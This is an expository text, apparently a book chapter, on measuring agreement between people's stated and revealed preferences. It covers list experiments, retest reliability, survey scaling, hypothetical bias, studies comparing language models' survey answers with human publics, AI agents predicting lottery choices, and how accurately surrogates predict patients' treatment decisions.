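A list experiment lets people report an unpopular view without revealing that they hold it. The investigator splits a sample at random into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless items, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many items apply to them, not which ones. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

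James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens (1997), in *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"*, used this method with white Americans. They asked how many things on a list made people angry or upset, such as a higher tax on petrol. The sensitive item was a black family moving in next door. In the South, the average count was 1.95 without that item and 2.37 with it, so about 42% of white southerners were angry at the idea. Elsewhere the averages were 2.28 and 2.24, which suggests that hardly anyone was. (The difference is slightly negative because the two groups are random samples.)

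People sometimes misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that it can make a government look popular until it falls, since each opponent sees only other people's public support. Timothy Frye and colleagues tested for it in Russia in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). They used list experiments, in which nobody can identify a respondent's answer. In early 2015, these put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. Most of the stated support therefore seems to have been sincere, or at least people expressed it even when their answers were hidden.

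A list experiment can correct a comparison between two publics, but it cannot show whether two individuals agree, because it protects respondents by hiding each person's answer from the investigator.

### Agreeing with oneself

Another problem is that a person's answers can change from one interview to the next. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he reported that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side of an issue in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

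Such instability limits how much agreement we can find with a survey. If two equally consistent agents' answers vary independently, they can't be expected to agree with each other more than each agrees with itself. For example, if two people each repeat 65% of their answers to a list of yes-or-no questions on a retest, we should expect them to agree on at most 65% of the questions, even if they want exactly the same things.

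When one agent is steadier, the limit lies between their two retest rates. To find it, subtract 50% from each rate, take the geometric mean of the results and add 50% back. A citizen with a retest rate of 65% and a legislator who never wavers can be expected to agree on at most

50 + √(15 × 50) ≈ 77%

of questions. This is how Omar, distracted by football, could agree with Nina more often than with himself. Correlations have a similar limit, which is the square root of the product of the two agents' retest correlations.

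A retest can make answers look less reliable than they are if people have changed their minds, which is more likely after two years, and more reliable than they are if people remember their previous answers. Asking several questions about the same subject and averaging the answers raises the limit, because random errors partly cancel.

### The same number with different meanings

On a scale from 0 to 10, one person may keep 10 for the best thing imaginable while another gives it to anything good. If the first rates a policy 7 and the second rates it 9, they may still want it equally.

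In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. The researchers then asked everyone to rate some imaginary people on the same scale. One of them lacked clean water, could not vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. When the researchers used these ratings to adjust for differences in how people used the scale, the order of the two countries reversed.

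The adjustment assumes that everyone understands the imaginary people in the same way and judges them by the standard they apply to themselves. An investigator can avoid that assumption by comparing only the order of each person's ratings, for example by checking whether two people both rate schools above roads. The order doesn't show how far apart the ratings are.

### Citizens and legislators

The common-scale problem becomes more serious when the two agents don't answer the same questions. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared the policy positions of American legislators with those of their constituents in 1963, mainly by calculating correlations. In 1977 Christopher Achen objected that a high correlation does not mean that legislators are close to the people they represent. Consider three districts and two possible sets of legislators, all on one scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right):

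| District | Average citizen | First legislators | Second legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Central | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| South | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Correlation with citizens | | 1 | 0 |
| Average squared distance from citizens | | 16.7 | 1 |

Legislators' positions can correlate perfectly with their constituents' positions even when every legislator is well to the right of their district. The correlation can also be zero when every legislator is within a point of their constituents. Achen proposed measuring the squared distance between the positions instead. This distance is meaningful only if both groups' positions are on the same scale. If legislators' positions come from their votes and citizens' positions come from a survey, the investigator can move all the legislators two points to the left without contradicting the data.

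Later researchers tried to fix the scale by asking citizens how they would have voted on real bills. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, tested whether this works. The method assumes that each person has a position *x* on a line from left to right, and that the probability of a yes to a question is

P(yes) = Φ(*βx* − *α*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The size of *β* shows how sharply answers to the question depend on ideology, and *α*/*β* is the position at which a person is equally likely to say yes or no. To put citizens and legislators on one scale, the investigator assumes that *α* and *β* are the same for both groups on the questions they share.

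She needs several shared questions to test the assumption, because she can always shift and stretch one group's scale to fit a single question, but the same shift and stretch may not fit several. Lewis and Tausanovitch fitted the model to two published data sets, first with a common scale and then with a separate scale for each group, and compared how many responses to the shared questions each version predicted correctly. In Stephen Jessee's data set, citizens answered some of 27 questions describing bills in the US Senate, such as one requiring child safety locks with guns. Joseph Bafumi and Michael Herron's data set had 8,219 citizens, 629 elected officials and 17 shared questions.

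| Correct predictions on shared questions | Jessee | Bafumi and Herron |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators, common scale | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Legislators, separate scales | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Citizens, common scale | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| Citizens, separate scales | 76.0% | 82.0% |

The common scale fits citizens well, because they far outnumber legislators and dominate the estimates, but it fits legislators noticeably worse. Statistical tests overwhelmingly rejected the common scale in both data sets.

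With a large sample, a test can reject an assumption that is nearly true, so the size of the error matters more than the rejection. Lewis and Tausanovitch calculated how far they could move the legislators before the fit worsened as much as it had under the common-scale assumption. In Jessee's data, they could shift every legislator by half a standard deviation or nearly double the distances between them. Anyone who accepts the assumption must therefore also accept errors large enough to change their conclusion about who is close to whom.

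The likely explanation is that the two groups are doing different things. A citizen gives a quick opinion on a few lines of text, while a legislator has staff to explain the bill, which may bundle several policies. The legislator may also vote for the bill to support a colleague. The vote may be a strategy, as when Frieden's firm asks for a tariff.

Comparisons of citizens' preferences with government policy also depend on which survey questions the investigator includes. Gilens concluded in 2005 that American policy was virtually unrelated to what low- and middle-income citizens want. Peter Enns, in an article excerpted in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), traces that finding to the decision to study only questions on which income groups differ. That decision introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole,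 and left out every case in which rich and poor wanted the same policy and got it.

### Putting a price on answers

An ordinary survey lets a respondent strongly agree with everything, so it doesn't show what she would give up. To make her choose, *The Priced Survey Methodology* (Seror, 2023) has her answer two questions freely on scales from 0 to 10, then answer them again several times with a limited budget. Each round starts her at a corner of the answer space, such as 0 on both questions, and every point she moves uses up part of the budget. The budget is always slightly too small for her to repeat her free answers.

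Suppose a respondent answers 7 for looking after oneself first and 5 for helping others when no tokens are needed. In another round, both answers start at 0, and each point takes one token on the first question and two on the second. She would need 17 tokens to give the same answers, but she has only 15. She could answer 7 and 4, or 5 and 5. Her choice shows which of her original answers she would rather keep.

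Because these choices resemble purchases, Seror could test them with the generalized axiom of revealed preference. In a trial with 100 online respondents and nine rounds, the average consistency index was 92%. The index is 1 minus Castillo and Freer's measure, the wasted share of the budget, so budgets had to shrink by 8% on average to remove the contradictions. About 60% of respondents had no contradictions. The test was not very demanding, though, because random answers would have produced a contradiction only 54% of the time.

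Seror also estimated each person's ideal answers from the priced rounds and found no correlation between these estimates and the free answers. If the estimates are right, ordinary survey answers are poor guides to what people want. But this is weak evidence against ordinary surveys, because the sample was small, the conditions were uncontrolled, and estimates from only eight priced rounds per person could be far off.

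In a larger trial with clearer results, *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024) asked 469 French respondents whether policy should support disadvantaged groups and whether it should support groups that contribute to the economy. Each person answered 19 priced rounds. The consistency index here is the largest share of rounds that fit a single ideal pair of answers, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 92%. It averaged 0.82, and random answers never reached 1. For the median respondent, the best-fitting ideal pairs covered less than 1% of the possible answers.

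The new version of the paper also shows that a finite set of answers can only test a necessary condition for a utility function with a single peak to fit them. The first version treated the axiom as proof that such a function fits.

The format helps compare two people mainly by separating where they stand from how much each question matters to them. Left-wing voters in the French sample put about 8 percentage points more weight on the question about disadvantaged groups than centrists did, although their ideal answers did not differ significantly. An ordinary survey would have missed this difference in weight. The weights also depend on how the survey elicits them, since asking about disadvantaged groups first also raised that question's weight by about 8 points. Each person's budgets depend on her free answers, so two respondents with different opinions take different tests.

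### Surveys put to language models

In 2023 researchers began giving language models survey questions to compare their answers with people's. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from about 1,500 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They found that the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers on climate change differ from Republicans'. Esin Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They found that one model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

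These studies compare the share of responses that each answer receives, and the results depend on how the distance between these distributions is measured. Suppose everyone in a country answers "strongly agree" on a four-point scale. The Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale, so a model that always answers "agree" is 0.33 away and one that always answers "strongly disagree" is 1 away. The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so both models are at the maximum distance. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both distances and their average. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), language models looked close to human security experts on a Jensen-Shannon measure but much further away on a chi-square measure, which penalised them for giving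 too much weight to rare answers.

A model's answers also depend on how the researcher asks. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) gave models the 62 statements of a popular political quiz. The models' answers changed when they could reply freely instead of having to pick one of the quiz's options, and when the prompt was reworded. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) tested whether a model's apparent cultural alignment is stable, whether alignment on some issues predicts alignment on others, and whether prompts can reliably steer it, and found serious problems with survey-based evaluations. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured the noise in 12 models' answers to questions used to place countries on a map of cultural values. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%), the noise was larger than the differences between models.

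Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the effect of one kind of rewording. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models and compared the answers with those of people in 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt gave only the question, in the local language. The others added that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table gives the average distance from the human answers, from 0 to 1:

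| Model | Question only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

(The first column uses everyone interviewed in the language as the comparison, and the others use only people in the particular country.)

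Three of the four models came closest to people's survey answers when they were predicting them. A good prediction shows that a model has information about a public, but not that it shares the public's preferences. The gains from predicting were largest on religion, and small or negative on trust in institutions and on democracy. Predicting brought GPT-5.4's answers much closer to those of people in Jordan, but hardly closer to those of people in Great Britain.

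The models also could not reach a distance of zero, because each gave one answer to each question while people's answers varied. If the public splits evenly among four ordered options, even the best single answer is at a distance of 0.33.

Some researchers get a distribution of answers from a model, either from the probabilities it assigns to each answer or by asking it to estimate what share of a population would choose each one. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) calls these the behaviour and knowledge distributions, respectively. The estimated shares usually match human publics better, while the probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that accurately describes a group's opinions often can't reproduce them when it generates answers one at a time. The answers a model gives for itself match human publics less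 well, but they are the closest measure of its own stated preferences, though they may not predict what it chooses.

### Matching a public and agreeing with a person

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with people one at a time. They asked ten models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 30 countries had answered, and asked each model every question 20 times. The score for a person and a model on one question is

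1 − (distance between their answers) / (number of options)

and the overall score is the average over questions that every model answered. It ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium 3.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, someone who always chose 5 would score about 0.75 by this formula, and someone who answered at random would score about 0.67. Real answers are not spread evenly, so the true baselines differ, but a score near 0.7 can occur without any shared opinion. Wightman and colleagues noticed this problem and checked how well a model that always chose the midpoint would fit different groups. They concluded that differences between groups mean more than the scores themselves, which changed when they resampled the models' answers.

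The models were closest to people in Sweden and furthest from people in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09. They were also closer to richer and better-educated people, and closer to Protestants than to Muslims. The midpoint check may explain some of this pattern, but it did not explain most of it.

Repeating each question shows how consistently the models answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15% and departed from its most common answer about a quarter of the time. Refusals are another source of error. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer 21% of the time, and the researchers had to drop eight questions that at least one model never answered. Several of these were on controversial subjects, where the models may differ most from people.

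A model can match the distribution of a population's answers perfectly and still often disagree with individual people in it. Suppose 60% of a public supports a policy and 40% opposes it. A model that answers yes 60% of the time matches this distribution exactly, but its answer agrees with a random person's only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always answers yes agrees with 60% of people, even though it matches the distribution badly. An assistant that should share its user's preferences therefore needs a different test from a simulator that should reproduce a public's opinions.

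Models' recommendations differ most from people's preferences where people are most divided. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares 25 models' recommendations in everyday situations with people's preferences between the same two actions. It finds substantial gaps between the distributions when people disagree, although no single recommendation could suit everyone in those cases.

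A model can also match a population's answers to each question separately while combining the answers in ways that nobody does. If half the population wants both higher taxes and more public spending and the other half wants neither, a model that answers each question separately and at random, with equal chances of yes and no, will match the results on both. But half the time it will answer yes to one and no to the other, a combination that nobody in the population holds.

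A person's background only partly predicts how closely they agree with a model. Wightman and colleagues used each respondent's country and 15 other characteristics, including education, income and religion, to predict this agreement, and could explain between 28% and 43% of the variation, depending on the model. A Swedish Protestant with a doctorate is more likely than most Europeans to give the same answers as these models, but her actual answers may still differ.

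## Experiments that compare what people say with what they choose

An opinion survey can compare what two people say, but it can't show how either would act. Some researchers therefore measure both what people say and what they choose. Economists have done this most often with money.

### Saying more than one would pay

Suppose Nina says she would pay up to €20 for a print, but will pay no more than €10 when a seller offers it to her. Her answer implies that she prefers the print to €15, but her behaviour implies that she prefers the €15. This difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay is called hypothetical bias. Interest in it grew after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing* (Crane, 2018), lawyers had to work out what it would cost to protect Alaska's wildlife and coast.

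To find out what people will really pay, researchers need a procedure in which buyers do best by answering honestly. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe a common one, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. The buyer names the highest price she would pay, and then a price is drawn at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the one she named, she must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't buy. If a print is worth €10 to Nina, naming €20 could force her to pay €15 for it, and naming €5 could prevent her from buying it for €8.

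Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, pooled more than 130 studies and found that people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2020), the latest pooled estimate across different kinds of goods, also found a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies. But for consumer goods alone, Schmidt and Bijmolt estimated that people overstated what they would spend by 21%.

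A few extreme results pull up the average ratio of stated to actual payment. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons in which this ratio ran from 0.76 to 25, with a mean of 2.60 but a median of 1.35. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found an average ratio of 3.2, which fell to 1.79 when they pooled the comparisons with enough data and gave the more precise ones more weight. They also warn that in many studies the hypothetical and real surveys differed in more than the stakes. Even the real payments are somewhat artificial, since most people in these experiments are spending money in a laboratory or a mock shop.

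Hypothetical answers can also understate what people would pay. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people bid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the bids were binding than when they were hypothetical. So an investigator can't correct for the bias by halving every stated amount.

One reason people usually overstate what they would pay may be that they think less about practical matters when no money is at stake. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports an experiment in which people who answered hypothetically were less likely to say they had considered whether they needed the good. Researchers have tried several remedies. Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's data, asking respondents how certain they were cut the gap by 99%, stressing that their answers mattered cut it by 95%, and warning them about the bias cut it by 41%. The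 warning is less dependable than that figure suggests. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve articles that tested a warning and printed its wording, and only three found that it clearly worked.

Making a hypothetical question more like shopping doesn't reliably reduce bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when respondents chose between options or accepted or refused a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred a price from choices among products than when they asked for it directly. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Murphy and colleagues counted yes-or-no questions about a price as choices, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted them as direct questions.

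If two people both double their true prices, their answers still show correctly who would pay more. The comparison can go wrong when one exaggerates more than the other. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that experiments have a similar problem. A researcher who wants to know how much more people will pay for food with a sustainability label needs the exaggeration to be the same with and without the label, and she can't check this by testing only unlabelled food. Some economists have taken a narrower result as a reason to stop paying participants, namely that some recent studies find no significant difference between average answers with real and hypothetical stakes. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the bias in an average and the bias in a difference sometimes had opposite signs.

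### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Two ways of measuring a preference can conflict even when the stakes are real. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose one bet from each pair and later bid for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other offered a bigger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often bid more for the one with the bigger prize. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal.

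Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had made each choice and each bid three times:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,600 points, 11 chances in 36 | 400 points, 35 chances in 36 |
| Lose | 150 points, 25 chances in 36 | 100 points, 1 chance in 36 |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| His bids | 500, 650 and 550 | 400, 400 and 400 |
| Times he chose it over the other | 0 | 3 |

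The two bets are worth almost the same on average. If the student valued A at 500 points or more and B at 400, he should have chosen A. He chose B every time and told the interviewer he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the pattern is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. If they don't adjust far enough, a big prize keeps the price high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the prize influences them less.

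Suppose that Nina and Omar both respond exactly as this student did. An investigator who asks Nina to choose and Omar to bid will record that she prefers B and he prefers A, and will wrongly report that they disagree. Mixing procedures can also hide a real difference. If Nina bids like the student and Omar is a gambler who chooses A, the investigator will report that they agree, although Nina would choose B.

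Using one procedure for both people avoids these errors. Murphy and colleagues applied the same rule when studying hypothetical bias, keeping a comparison only if the researchers had used the same mechanism for stated and actual payments. Nine studies had no comparison that qualified.

### When choices mislead

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons not to treat people's choices as their true preferences and their words as an imperfect report of them. Its main example is the value people place on staying alive.

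Economists often infer this value from pay. Say roofers earn €1,000 a year more than other builders and face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying at work each year. Ten thousand roofers together then receive an extra €10 million a year for one additional expected death, so they appear to value a life at €10 million. But roofing is also cold and dirty work. If €400 of the extra pay makes up for that, the figure drops to €6 million, and the economist may have no way to measure how much of the extra pay is for the danger. People who become roofers may also mind danger less than others do. And the calculation assumes that workers can weigh a very small change in risk, which people do badly.

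Poor self-control and inattention also make choices a less reliable guide to preferences. A driver who values her life very highly may still forget her seat belt. An investigator who watched her drive would conclude that she cares little about her safety, but would get a more accurate answer by asking her.

Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by having Americans choose between pairs of written life stories. They randomly varied the income and age at death in each story, so unmeasured differences between jobs could not distort the results, and participants did not have to judge small probabilities. But the choices had no real consequences, so they may differ from what participants would choose in real life, a problem known as hypothetical bias.

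### Instructing an AI agent by words or by choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested words and choices against each other by having an AI agent act on each. They wanted to know whether such an agent would predict a person's decisions better from her written instructions or from a record of what she had chosen before. Each participant went through four steps:

1. She chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. The screen showed the average payment, the variability and a few other statistics for each lottery.
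2. She wrote a prompt describing how she liked to choose between lotteries. She could look back at her choices, and she had to stay on the page for at least a minute.
3. She decided whether an AI agent acting for her should receive her choices or her prompt.
4. She chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs. She did not know that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents.

The researchers then set up two agents for each participant, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The data agent received the participant's first 13 choices, and the prompt agent received her prompt. Both predicted her choices on the new pairs. The match rate is the share of these choices that an agent predicted correctly, or the percentage agreement between the agent and the person.

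Participants had good reason to take each step seriously. Each received $5 plus a bonus from one lottery in the new pairs. A random draw determined whether she got the lottery picked by the data agent, by the prompt agent, by the agent she had delegated to or by herself, so a vague prompt could cost her money. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang dropped six whose prompts were useless and 23 who had pasted text into their prompts, leaving 267.

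| What the prediction used | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is statistically clear, but it amounts to less than half a question in 13. It looks larger compared with the 65% scored by an agent that guessed what people in general would choose, because her prompt added 6 points to that score and her choices added 9. Every agent ran on the same model, so the differences come entirely from what each agent knew about her. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that a system has preferences of its own.

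We don't know how close 74% is to the best possible score. The new pairs resembled the old ones, but the experiment never repeated a question exactly, so it can't show how often people would have given the same answer twice.

An agent that saw two choices from the harder pairs did about as well as the prompt agent, but one that saw two choices from the easy pairs did worse, probably because nearly everyone answers the easy pairs the same way.

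Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the prompts, from the same choices and under the same instructions, the match rate rose to 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the data agent's. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own, and used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. This shows that a written prompt can contain the necessary information, but not that people could have supplied it, because Claude's prompts summarized their choices. The result also depends on which model writes the prompts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT's own prompts did no better than people's, but GPT reached 74% when it used Claude's.

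Choices worked better for only some people. The data agent did better for 46% of participants, the prompt agent did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this split must be due to chance, because one question changes a participant's match rate by nearly 8 points.

### Allais-type choices

Six of the 13 pairs in each set tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. The pairs below use the same probabilities as three of those in the first set, with prizes of $30 and $40 for illustration:

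| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 |
| Pair 2 | $30 for certain | 20% chance of $40, 75% chance of $30 |
| Pair 3 | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |

Someone who maximises expected utility must take the same option in all three pairs, unless she is indifferent. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0. She takes option 1 in the first pair if

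*u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(40)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives the condition for taking option 1 in the third pair:

0.25 × *u*(30) > 0.2 × *u*(40)

Adding 0.75 × *u*(30) to both sides of that condition gives the condition for the second pair. Yet many people choose the certain $30 and then, in the third pair, choose the chance of $40. Switching between pairs 1 and 3 is called the common ratio effect, and between pairs 2 and 3 the common consequence effect. People can also switch in the opposite direction.

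Each participant had four opportunities to switch in the first set of questions. A quarter never switched, about half switched once or twice, and 23% switched three or four times. Those who never switched were about equally predictable from their prompts and from their choices. Each switch lowered the prompt agent's match rate by 4.1 points and the data agent's by 2.6, so the data agent's match rate was about 7 points higher for people who switched all four times.

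Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts to describe. An expected-utility maximiser only has to convey how much she values different sums, while someone who treats certainty as special also has to explain how she weighs probabilities. Carelessness could also explain some of the switching, since a person who chose at random would switch twice on average. Carelessness would make her harder to predict from either her prompt or her choices, but it doesn't obviously explain why predictions from her prompt would be affected more.

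Participants were poor at judging which agent would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56% delegated to the agent that did better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most participants (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. Because only 13 questions determined which agent did better, even a well-informed participant would sometimes have chosen the one that did worse.

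### How far the three-point gap generalises

The result holds for both Claude and GPT-5.4. It may not carry over to other kinds of decision, mainly because Ellis and Huang scored both agents by what people went on to choose. If Omar orders burgers at the table but wants to eat salad, an agent that knows his past orders will predict burgers and be scored as correct. An agent that has read his request for salad will be scored as wrong, even if it is right about what he wants. Choices are a fairly good standard for lotteries over a few dollars, because these offer little temptation and neither option is more respectable than the other. Ellis and Huang accept that where people lack self-control or give socially desirable answers, it may be unclear what an agent should try to match.

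The new lotteries were also close copies of the old ones, with slightly different numbers or stakes ten times as high, and past choices are most useful when new choices resemble them. A diner with a peanut allergy can say so in a few words, but her last two orders may reveal nothing about it. People can also forget to mention something that matters to them. In Ellis and Huang's own example, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The agent might have learned from her earlier bookings that she avoids long layovers. The participants also wrote their prompts once, without seeing what the agent did with them, and a person who could correct its mistakes might do better.

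For these reasons, the three-point figure probably applies only to decisions much like these lotteries. It is more likely that short instructions leave out things that a few well-chosen questions would reveal, and that people don't notice the omission. An assistant could use both kinds of evidence, but it would need a way to settle conflicts between them. When the two agents' predictions differed, a third agent that received both the prompt and the choices followed the prompt 67% of the time if it was Claude and 49% of the time if it was GPT-5.4.

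## How well one party predicts another's choices

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to choose a treatment, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or adult child. In the United States, surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made. Their task resembles that of Ellis and Huang's AI agents, which tried to predict a person's choices from what they knew about her. Researchers have studied surrogates for decades, so they are the best-documented case of one party predicting another's choices.

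### Patients and surrogates

Studies usually question the patient and the surrogate separately. A researcher might ask the patient to imagine that a stroke has left her in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little hope of waking, and then ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped. The surrogate hears the same scenario and predicts her answer. The surrogate's accuracy is the percentage of predictions that match the patient's answers.

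*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, pooled 16 studies covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned as next of kin. According to a summary of the review in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy was 79% for scenarios set in the patient's current health but only 58% for scenarios involving dementia.

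*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of dementia and similar conditions. Surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. Both extremes came from one study of 14 pairs, in which all the surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description of the disease.

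Clayton and colleagues found no research on whether 71% is high or low. To judge that, we need to know how well someone could predict a patient's choices without knowing anything about the patient.

### How 96% agreement can give a kappa of 0.18

In another paper called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency-department patients, none of whom had come in with a stroke, and a friend or relative of each. The first of four scenarios described a stroke and offered a choice between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment:

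| | Patient: yes to tPA | Patient: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: yes to tPA | 191 | 4 | 195 |
| Surrogate: no | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 195 | 5 | 200 |

The answers matched in 192 of the 200 pairs, or 96%. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and so did 97.5% of the surrogates. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, both people would have said yes in 0.975 × 0.975 of the pairs and no in 0.025 × 0.025 of them, for a total of 95.125%. Therefore

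kappa = (0.96 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) = 0.18

Chance alone would have produced about 190 matches, only two fewer than the surrogates achieved. Kappa is also very unstable here. Only one pair agreed on refusing, and if the surrogate in that pair had said yes, kappa would have been −0.02.

Bryant and colleagues think that kappa understates the agreement, and they also report Gwet's AC1, which is 0.96. AC1 puts chance agreement at 4.9%, rather than kappa's 95.1%, because it assumes that people who nearly all give the same answer are seldom guessing. The plain figure of 96% is enough for a doctor who wants to know how often surrogates would make the same choice as the patients. Neither index is much help if she wants to know whether surrogates can identify the patients who would refuse. Five patients refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates also refused it.

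The surrogates did worse in all four scenarios than a rule that gives every patient the most common answer:

| Choice | Surrogates | Most common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| tPA or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| tPA or a trial that favours the treatment doing better so far | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

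The rule has an advantage because it uses the patients' own answers to find the most common one. Even so, the surrogates' scores provide little evidence that they knew anything particular about the patients.

Some surrogates may have answered for themselves instead of predicting the patient's choice. Bryant and colleagues worded the scenarios identically for surrogates and patients, then asked the surrogates how certain they were that the patient had made the same choice. To the extent that surrogates answered for themselves, the percentages measure how often the two people want the same thing rather than how well one knows what the other wants.

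### Sharing, knowing and projecting

A surrogate may predict correctly because she knows what the patient wants. She may also be projecting, which means assuming that the patient wants what she wants. A surrogate who projects is right whenever she and the patient share a preference.

To tell whether a surrogate knows the patient's wishes or is only projecting her own, a researcher needs to know what the patient wants, what the surrogate would want for herself, and what she predicts for the patient. Pairs who want different things are the most informative, because on a yes-or-no question a surrogate who only projects will be wrong about every one of those patients.

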